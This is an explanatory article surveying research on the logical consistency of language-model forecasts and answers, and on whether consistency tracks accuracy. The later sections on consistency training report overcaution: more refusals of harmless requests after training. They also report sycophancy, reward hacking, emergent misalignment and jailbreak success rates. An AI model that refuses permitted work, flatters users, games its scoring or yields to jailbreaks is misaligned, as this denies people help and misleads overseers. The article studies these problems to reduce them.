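In both pairs, the sum of the probabilities differs from one by 0.10, so a measure based on that distance treats them alike. But the consequences can be very different. In the first pair, the model's answers put the chance that the event won't happen at 50% and 60%. In the second, they put it at 11% and 1%. An insurer covering that risk would charge 11 times as much if it relied on the 11% answer instead of the 1% answer. V reflects this difference by scoring the second pair more than five times higher. Paleka and colleagues count a score of 0.01 or more as a violation, so the first pair barely counts as one.

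Andrews and Sarkar (2026) weight small probabilities differently. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, they keep the prices fixed and limit the total amount the trader can bet. For a negation pair, the guaranteed profit is then half the distance between the sum of the two probabilities and one, which is 0.05 in both columns. Their score is easy to interpret because it equals the smallest adjustment that would make the forecasts coherent, measured by the largest change to any single forecast. V is more useful when the difference between 1% and 11% matters.

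### Ten checks and their link to accuracy

If inconsistent forecasters are also inaccurate, a consistency test could help identify the better forecaster years before the outcomes are known. Paleka and colleagues tested this with questions whose answers had become known only after the models' training data ended. They took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 from news articles. GPT-4o wrote logically related questions, and a model then rejected sets in which the intended relationship didn't hold. The forecasters answered each question separately.

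The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster that always says 50% scores 0.25. The table shows how strongly V correlated with the Brier score across forecasters. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

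| Check | Rule | Forecasting sites | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of A have the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) is at most P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
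| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A, B and C) | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
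| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Only one correlation exceeded 0.9, for the conditional check on questions from the forecasting sites. The negation check gave opposite results on the two sets of questions. Results also depended on how the researchers measured inconsistency. Their second measure compares each gap with the random error of a forecaster that estimates probabilities from a limited number of simulations. With this measure, the correlation for expected evidence on the forecasting sites rose from 0.20 to 0.77, but the correlation for negation on the news questions was still negative (−0.13).

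One reason the negation check is a weak guide may be that an uninformative forecaster can pass it. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that always says 50% passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. It fails the conditional check because it gives "A and B" a 50% chance, while its probabilities for A and for B given A multiply to 25%. To pass that check, a forecaster has to give different events different probabilities that are consistent with each other.

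These correlations come from at most 15 forecasters, built from eight kinds of model. The researchers left out any that did worse than always saying 50%. With 14 forecasters, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.49 is about −0.05 to 0.81. Even that range is too narrow, because several forecasters were the same model with and without written reasoning. The negative result for negation could easily be due to chance, and the 0.92 is the highest of 40 correlations.

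General capability could also explain the link, since a more capable model may be both more consistent and more accurate. The forecasters' error rates on college-level exam questions had a correlation with their Brier scores of 0.55 on the forecasting-site questions and 0.38 on the news questions. These correlations are only slightly below those for all ten checks combined, so the consistency test may mostly measure general capability. It would be more useful to know whether a single model's least consistent forecasts are also its least accurate, because that would tell a user which forecasts to distrust.

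The researchers also built a test with 900 questions about events up to 2028 and 3,000 sets of related questions. When reasoning step by step, GPT-4o broke the negation rule on 49% of pairs. Reasoning models of the time weren't reliably better. OpenAI's o1-mini, for example, broke it on 58% of pairs from the forecasting sites and 52% of those from news articles.

### Newer models

Andrews and Sarkar found a stronger link between coherence and accuracy in 15 newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. They showed each model a stock's returns over the past 60 days and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given range. For each stock they asked 14 such questions in separate conversations, covering four ranges and their combinations. In one case, GPT-OSS-120B gave probabilities of 40.00% and 38.33% to two neighbouring ranges but 81.67% to the two together,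 instead of their sum, 78.33%. If contracts were priced at these probabilities, a trader could profit by buying contracts on the two separate ranges and selling one on the combined range.

The researchers' rankings of the models by coherence and by accuracy had a correlation of 0.91. The models differed much more in coherence than in accuracy. Making GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts coherent required moving each by at most 0.2 percentage points on average, while for Mistral Small 3.2, at least one forecast had to move by about 20 points. The models' Brier scores, which measure accuracy, ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216.

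This doesn't rule out general capability as the common cause. Both scores also come from the same answers, so a model that misreads "does not fall in this range" will do badly on both. The stock returns may also have been in some models' training data, which would improve their accuracy even if they had no skill at forecasting.

Coherence also depends on how the researcher asks. GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when Andrews and Sarkar added a news headline about the company, or a note saying that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning. A note saying that the person's gut feeling was around 70% had one of the largest effects. Averaging repeated answers helped only modestly, because 95% of the answers were the same all five times. When the researchers asked all 14 questions together, the incoherence almost disappeared.

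The last result may help explain why some studies find little inconsistency. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent consistency scores for most models on sets of outcomes for one event, such as a bitcoin price above $200,000 and a price above $220,000. This test is easier if the model sees the outcomes side by side, because it can then adjust its forecasts to fit together. It can't do that when people ask about related events in separate conversations.

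The consistency of a model's forecasts also depends on how researchers obtain the probabilities. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, gave Qwen3.8-27B a set of 480 pairs of opposite questions about how to label a text. When the model wrote its probabilities as numbers, the sum for each pair differed from 100% by an average of 12 percentage points. When the researchers instead used the probability the model gave to "yes" as its first token, the average difference was 29 points. For JEV, which outputs probabilities directly, it was 6 points.

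Li and colleagues also mention a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for opposite events added up to almost exactly 100%. But newer models can still contradict themselves about the future. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 access to web search and asked it to forecast 1,587 events and, separately, their opposites. The sum of the two probabilities typically differed from 100% by about 22 percentage points (root mean square). One possible reason is that the model searched separately for each question and may have found different evidence.

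Good calibration doesn't guarantee coherence. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events it gives a 70% chance happen. Calibration is an average over many forecasts, so it can hide contradictions between individual ones. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) found that models gave lower confidence to the logically easier of two questions 31% of the time. Common methods for improving calibration left such violations unchanged.

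### Does removing contradictions improve forecasts?

The consistent probability *r* in the betting calculation could also be used to repair forecasts. Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster, which asks a model the original question and related ones, then returns the probability that an arbitrageur would settle on. For example, if GPT-4o-mini gives an event 50% and its opposite 60%, the system returns 45%.

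One round of repair doesn't guarantee consistency. If someone asks the system about the opposite event, it writes the opposite of that question, which may be worded differently from the original question and so may get a different forecast. The researchers therefore applied the repair up to four times. They tried only a few of the ten checks because four rounds with all ten would have cost about $2,500 per question.

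These are the results for GPT-4o-mini on the news questions after four rounds of repair. Lower is better in every row.

| | No repair | Repaired with negation | Repaired with paraphrases | Repaired with expected evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation score | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.025 |
| Paraphrase score | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Conditional score | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.040 |
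| Average of all ten | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.017 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.173 |

Each repair improved results on the check it used. The negation repair removed most negation violations but doubled the conditional score and made the forecasts less accurate. The other two repairs slightly improved accuracy, and the expected-evidence repair also improved results on the other checks shown. Overall, Paleka and colleagues found no reliable improvement in accuracy or in results on the checks that a repair didn't use.

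Combining two forecasts can make the better one less accurate. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a model that says a candidate has a 40% chance of winning by at least 1 point and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, and the smallest change that makes the forecasts consistent sets both to 45%. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the change makes it wrong. Forecasts on negated questions may often be the worse of the two. In their data, GPT-5.1 had a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.176 on negated questions and 0.152 on the originals.

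They therefore trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to read GPT-5.1's reasoning for each group of related questions before revising the forecasts. Its training rewarded accuracy, consistency and staying close to the original forecasts. They compared it with simpler methods and with versions that lacked one ingredient:

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
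| Full method | −9.3% | −86% |
| No reward for consistency | −9.7% | −52% |
| No access to the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |
| Ten answers to the same question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% |
| Average of ten forecasts, without the trained model | −6.6% | −42% |
| Smallest change that makes the forecasts consistent | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make its forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% |

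The inconsistency column combines negation with a similar rule for three or more outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. For negation alone, the full method reduced the squared error by 89%, so the typical gap fell from about 22 points to 7.

This revises the earlier result by showing that a system can remove most contradictions and become more accurate at the same time. But it doesn't show that removing them caused the gain, because accuracy improved about as much without the reward for consistency, and nearly as much when the model saw only repeated answers to one question. Access to the reasoning made the biggest difference. The two methods that enforced perfect consistency did much less for accuracy, and one of them made it worse.

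There is better evidence that learning to forecast makes models more consistent. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 questions written from news articles. They rewarded it for correct predictions and well-judged probabilities, but not for consistency. The model still became much more consistent on Paleka and colleagues' long-term checks. Training also removed about half of the inconsistency in Yuan and colleagues' model when it included no reward for consistency.

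## Why consistent answers can still be wrong

Training a model to make accurate forecasts also makes its forecasts more consistent. Training it to be consistent is a less reliable way to make it accurate, because a model can pass a consistency test for reasons largely unrelated to whether its answers are true.

The simplest reason consistent answers can be wrong is that the model has a false belief. A model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia will answer "yes" to "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?" and "no" to "Is some other city the capital of Australia?" Both answers are wrong, and rewording the questions won't help because the mistake comes from the belief.

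A model can also answer consistently by using a shortcut, a clue that appears in both prompts. Suppose each prompt contains a film review and the sentence "Alice thinks it is positive". A model that copies Alice will call the review positive whether it is asked if the review is positive or if it is negative, even when Alice is wrong. Models that identify any well-written text as their own use quality as a shortcut in the same way.

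A fixed stance has the same effect. For example, a safety grader might call every reply harmless, whichever way the question is worded.

Researchers can catch some consistent errors without knowing the right answers. If they suspect that a model is copying Alice's opinion, they can reverse that opinion and see whether the model's verdict reverses too. If a grader gives the same verdict on very different replies, it probably has a fixed stance. A false belief is harder to catch because someone has to check the answer against an outside source.

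### How often models repeat a wrong answer

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how often models repeat a wrong answer. They recorded a model's answer to a science or trivia question at temperature 0, then sampled 15 more at temperature 0.5. If the first answer was wrong and the other 15 all matched it in meaning, they counted it as a "self-consistent error".

They did this with nine Qwen and Llama models, from 1 to 72 billion parameters. Compared with small models, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. A larger model's mistakes are therefore more likely to be ones that repeating the question can't catch.

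Tan and colleagues also tested methods for detecting wrong answers. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions. Each number is the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| How much the meaning varies between samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
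| How improbable the answer is to the model | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| A classifier trained on the model's activations | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same, plus a second model's activations | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The 0.46 is not very surprising, because a self-consistent error has no variation by definition, so a method that looks for variation can't detect it. The other methods also did worse, including the classifier with access to the model's activations, and this is more informative than the 0.46.

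Adding a second model helped because models rarely share these errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Asking a different model may therefore expose an error that no rewording of the question would.

Repeated errors also undermine majority voting, in which a model answers several times and the most common answer is used. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%, a majority vote over nine answers is right only 27% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on a set of hard science problems. Voting lowered accuracy on 57% of the problems for one model and 66% for the other.

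### What reasoning does to wrong answers

In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) asked whether models repeat their mistakes more when they reason before answering. For the main comparison, Althoubi ran each of two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, so differences in size or training could not explain the results. The study also included four other models and collected 74,944 samples in total, with eight samples per problem for each model and setting across 1,171 problems.

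The measure was the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same problem match. For example, if three of a model's five wrong answers are 12 and two are 15, four of the ten possible pairs match, so the probability is 40%.

| Problem set | Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | Qwen3-32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 38% | 51% | 30% | 49% |
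| AIME (competition mathematics) | 14% | 26% | 10% | 19% |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 22% | 25% | 16% | 59% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science, four options) | 65% | 77% | 61% | 74% |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects, ten options) | 60% | 75% | 59% | 77% |

In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched more often with reasoning on. Several of the differences could be due to chance, so the evidence is mainly the overall pattern. Reasoning also leaves a smaller and probably harder set of problems unsolved, which could explain the increase. Althoubi therefore looked only at problems on which the model made at least two errors both with and without reasoning. The increase remained in all nine comparisons that had enough of these problems. The excluded comparison was the one with the large increase for AMC.

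Reasoning also makes errors much rarer, so this doesn't mean that it causes more repeated errors overall. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B gave at least two wrong answers to 117 problems with reasoning off and to 25 with it on. Across all ten comparisons, the average share of problems with fewer than half the answers right fell from 37% to 14%.

### Repeating a prompt and rewording it

Both studies repeated a single prompt, so they show only part of what would happen with different wordings. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time under every wording, it will also do so when any one wording is repeated. But some errors that recur when a prompt is repeated would disappear if its wording or layout changed. Althoubi cites a 2026 study by Ding in which shuffling the options in multiple-choice questions cut the accuracy of majority answers from 50% to 29%. Some of the original agreement had come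 from the positions of the options.

The finding about matching wrong answers doesn't apply to inverted pairs of yes/no questions. Each question has only one wrong answer, so two wrong answers always match after recoding, whether or not the model reasons. The important figure for these pairs is how often a model gets both wordings wrong, which neither study measured.

The finding is more relevant to open questions, such as how many pages a book has. On these questions, a reasoning model that is wrong may be more likely to give the same wrong answer twice. In the Qwen3 models, agreement between samples predicted correctness slightly less well with reasoning on, though not on every set of problems. Nobody has shown that this also happens when the two questions are worded differently.

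### Does consistency track competence?

Consistency would be especially useful in philosophy, where there is often no agreed answer to check against. Oesterheld's example is whether insects are conscious. Developers can't reward a model for getting this right, but they can often agree that two versions of a question should get the same answer. If more consistent models also reason better, developers could use consistency in place of known answers.

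Oesterheld tested this with the reworded critiques described earlier. Each model received one score for how much its ratings changed when the wording did, and another for how often it ranked critiques in the wrong order. Across 32 models, the two scores had a correlation of 0.38, so less consistent models tended to rank critiques worse. This leaves out one Qwen model that was about ten times as inconsistent as the next worst. Including it lowered the correlation to 0.19, which could easily be due to chance, but barely changed the correlation based only on the models' ranks on the two scores.

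A second test used a single model, GPT-5 Nano, with 116 random combinations of prompt and temperature. Oesterheld considers this test more important because it comes closer to testing whether making a model more consistent also makes it more competent. The correlation was 0.24, which is unlikely to be chance but means that consistency accounted for only about 6% of the variation in ranking errors. Both scores were noisy, which tends to weaken a correlation, so the true link may be stronger. The same test on Claude 3 Haiku showed almost no correlation (0.03), and Oesterheld couldn't collect more data because Anthropic had retired the model.

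A tester can't rely on this link to choose a model, since GPT-4.1 Nano was among the most consistent models despite being a weak one. General capability may also explain part of the correlation across models. A commenter on Oesterheld's post had found that consistency clearly rises with capability, and expected this to confound many of the results. None of these tests used inverted pairs, so a model could do well on them by always leaning the same way.

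In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) found a stronger link using questions with known answers. They placed a related but irrelevant sentence before each question. For example, "Many tourists visited the ancient castle during the weekend" came before a sum about visitors to Buckingham Palace. They compared 30 answers to the original question with 30 answers to the altered versions. They call the stability of the answers "cross-contextual consistency".

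The table shows how well this and two other kinds of consistency separated right answers from wrong ones, averaged over 16 models. As before, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Task | Same prompt repeated | Paraphrases | Irrelevant sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Long factual texts | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Computer code | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
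| Short factual questions | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Common sense | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| High-school statistics | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

On every task, paraphrases did slightly worse than repeating the prompt. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model writing the paraphrases sometimes changed the meaning. If so, some of the instability came from faulty pairs.

The method is weak when models are consistently wrong. Wu and colleagues found a cluster of statistics questions on which accuracy was low but answers were stable, perhaps because the models shared the same misconceptions.

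The two studies' results are compatible because Wu and colleagues used consistency to find answers to distrust, while Oesterheld used it to find models or settings to prefer. Questions vary widely in difficulty, and models tend to answer the easy ones both correctly and consistently, which helps testers use consistency to separate right answers from wrong ones. A tester can therefore treat an inconsistent answer as a warning on many factual tasks. There is much less support for choosing between models by their consistency, especially on questions with no agreed answer.

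Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) found in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* that more consistent models reproduced more clinical errors that physicians had confirmed, even after accounting for general test scores. To measure consistency, they asked ten models to produce something with a given property, such as a valid example of a medical concept, and later to judge whether it had that property. The finding is a correlation among so few models, and the cases came from a collection of mistakes that models had already made, so it may not hold for medical questions in general. The study also tested a different kind of consistency from the one inverted pairs measure.

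### Searching for truth inside a model

Researchers have also used consistency to look for what a model knows, without relying on what it says. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations. Their method works as follows:

1. Take a yes/no question and write it out with each answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".

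2. Record the model's activations for both versions, and subtract the average for all the "Yes" versions or all the "No" versions. This makes it harder for the probe to rely on the last word.

3. Train the probe to give each version a probability of being true, without telling it the right answers. The two probabilities should add up to one, and one of them should be close to zero.

If p₊ is the probability for the "Yes" version and p₋ the probability for the "No" version, training minimises this penalty:

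(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + (the smaller of p₊ and p₋)²

The first part enforces consistency. The second stops the probe from satisfying it by giving every statement 50%.

Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for leaning toward one answer. A probe trained on the right answers reached 83.7%. When the prompt included wrong answers to earlier questions, one model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's didn't fall. Burns and colleagues argued that the method works because few features of a model's activations other than truth are likely to satisfy the consistency condition.

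Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes/no feature of a question can satisfy it. The probe only has to give the "Yes" version a probability of 1 when the question has the feature and 0 when it doesn't, and do the opposite for the "No" version. For "Are cats reptiles?", four possible probes would give these results:

| What the probe does | p₊ | p₋ | Penalty |
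|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks the truth | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Says "yes" if the question mentions an animal | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Is always undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Calls every statement true | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The penalty rules out the last two but can't distinguish the probe that tracks the truth from the one that detects animals, or a probe that is always right from one that is always wrong. Burns and colleagues dealt with the second problem by using whichever interpretation of the probe's output gave the higher accuracy.

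The proof shows that such probes can exist but not that training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts containing film reviews, using the same word in both versions of a pair. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the probes instead identified the added word perfectly. When the prompts included Alice's opinion of the review, the probes learned to predict that opinion. A standard method that ignores consistency and looks for the largest differences between activations gave similar results, so the consistency condition probably contributed little.

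Adding more consistency rules might exclude random words, but Farquhar and colleagues doubt it would solve the problem. A language model can represent other people's beliefs, and those beliefs can be perfectly coherent.

The mathematical point also applies to a chatbot's answers. A model can judge texts by any rule, even an irrelevant one, and pass every inverted pair if it words its answers to match the rule's verdicts. But the proof doesn't show how often this happens. The researchers trained their probes only to satisfy the consistency condition, so the probes could learn whichever suitable feature stood out most. Developers usually train a chatbot to predict text and to give answers that people or automatic checks approve of, which gives some reason to expect its consistent answers to be true. That reason becomes weaker if developers start training the chatbot for consistency itself.

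### The case for training models to be consistent

Training can remove a contradiction by changing either the wrong answer or the right one. In the earlier example of 100 pairs, 12 were contradictory, the model got both answers wrong in 14, and the error rate was 20%. Suppose training removes all 12 contradictions. If the model now gets both answers right in nine of those pairs and both wrong in three, the error rate falls to 17%. If it gets both right in three and both wrong in nine, the error rate rises to 23%. This may be what happened when ArbitrageForecaster removed most contradictions between negated forecasts but made them less accurate.

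Consistency training can work well when researchers already know which of the two answers is better. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) took a model's own answers to plain prompts and trained it to give the same answers when the prompts also contained something it should ignore, such as a user's wrong opinion or a trick for getting around safety rules. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, this cut the success rate of such tricks on one test from 67.8% to 2.9%. It also reduced sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users when they are wrong, without lowering scores on a general knowledge test.

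The method doesn't need newly written answers, so developers don't have to update a set of examples whenever they change their guidelines or improve the model. But it made Gemini refuse more harmless requests that looked harmful. For the jailbreak tests, Irpan and colleagues trained only on requests that the model had refused when they were asked plainly. They warn that the method could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe.

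Consistency can also replace some human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a search for labels that don't contradict each other and that the model can predict from one another. An assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained with such labels performed about as well as one trained with human supervision. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers an explanation for such results, proving that this kind of training succeeds when the pretrained model already closely approximates the process that produced the data. That condition is plausible for common tasks, but hard to check on questions that nobody can answer reliably.

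In training on majority votes, a model answers a problem many times and receives a reward for each answer that matches the most common one. If the model isn't good enough to begin with, the most common answer may be wrong, and the reward then makes it more common still. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a self-reinforcing loop. The paper also found that wrong majorities become much more frequent as problems get harder.

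Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that majority-vote rewards initially helped only Qwen models with extra training in mathematics. A general-purpose Qwen model improved for a while on science questions, then collapsed after 500 training steps as it converged on a single output. Training can create a fixed stance in this way because giving the same output every time guarantees agreement. A small Llama model benefited from the rewards only after the researchers had trained it on worked examples of reasoning.

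### When consistency training makes behaviour worse

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested how consistency training affects models that already behave badly. They trained 108 models to misbehave in one of four ways, applied seven kinds of consistency training, and measured whether the bad behaviour became more or less common. In five of the methods, the model produces its own training answers, for example by choosing its most confident answer out of three or by revising a draft. The other two, which Irpan and colleagues also tested, train the model to respond to the plain and altered prompts in the same way, one by matching its answers and the other by matching its activations.

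| Bad behaviour | Runs in which it became less common, all methods | Average change, matching answers | Average change, matching activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | 63% | −48.5 points | −55.2 points |
| Emergent misalignment (broad bad behaviour after narrow training, such as on risky financial advice) | 72% | −17.5 points | −17.2 points |
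| Spurious correlations (relying on misleading clues in restaurant reviews) | 50% | −13.2 points | +9.5 points |
| Sycophancy (confirming a user's wrong answer in arithmetic) | 25% | +10.0 points | +18.8 points |

Reward hacking mostly decreased and sycophancy mostly increased. Africa and Mani's sycophantic models often gave bad answers even to plain prompts, so the training taught them to repeat those answers to other prompts. The increase seems to conflict with Irpan and colleagues' result, but they started with ordinary models, whose answers to plain prompts were usually good.

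Africa and Mani also proved under what conditions one common type of consistency training makes bad behaviour more common. In this type, the model writes several answers to a prompt and is trained on the one that a scoring method rates highest. This makes bad behaviour more common if higher-scoring answers are more likely to be bad, and less common if they are less likely to be. The effect is stronger when there are more answers to choose from.

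For example, suppose half of a model's answers are sycophantic and the scoring method always scores them above honest ones. Choosing the highest-scoring of three answers then gives a sycophantic one unless all three are honest, so 87.5% of the chosen answers are sycophantic. If honest answers always score higher, only 12.5% are. If the scores are unrelated to sycophancy, the share stays at 50%.

This condition explained little of what happened in the experiments. In most cases, high-scoring answers were about as likely to be bad as low-scoring ones, so selection should have had almost no effect. In a test on reward hacking, training on a single answer with no selection worked about as well as choosing among several.

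Africa and Mani therefore also trained models on one ordinary answer per prompt, without any step to make the answers consistent. Reward hacking and emergent misalignment still became less common in most runs, so much of the apparent benefit of consistency training may come from training a model on its own answers to new prompts. Sycophancy didn't increase in this comparison, which suggests that the steps for selecting or revising answers caused the increase elsewhere.

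They suggest that sycophancy survives because it is a stable behavior, whereas reward hacking takes many different forms. As evidence, they found that two models of different sizes produced much more similar training answers for sycophancy than for reward hacking. The explanation fits the results, but they didn't test whether stability was the cause.

The results may not apply to most finished chatbots, because sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in the pretrained Llama models but hardly changed in the versions already trained as chatbots. Model size may also matter, since consistency training made reward hacking more common in a few runs with 70-billion-parameter models. None of the seven methods used inverted pairs, so the effect of training on such pairs is still unknown. Africa and Mani advise developers to reduce sycophancy before they train for consistency, and to rerun their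 safety tests afterwards.
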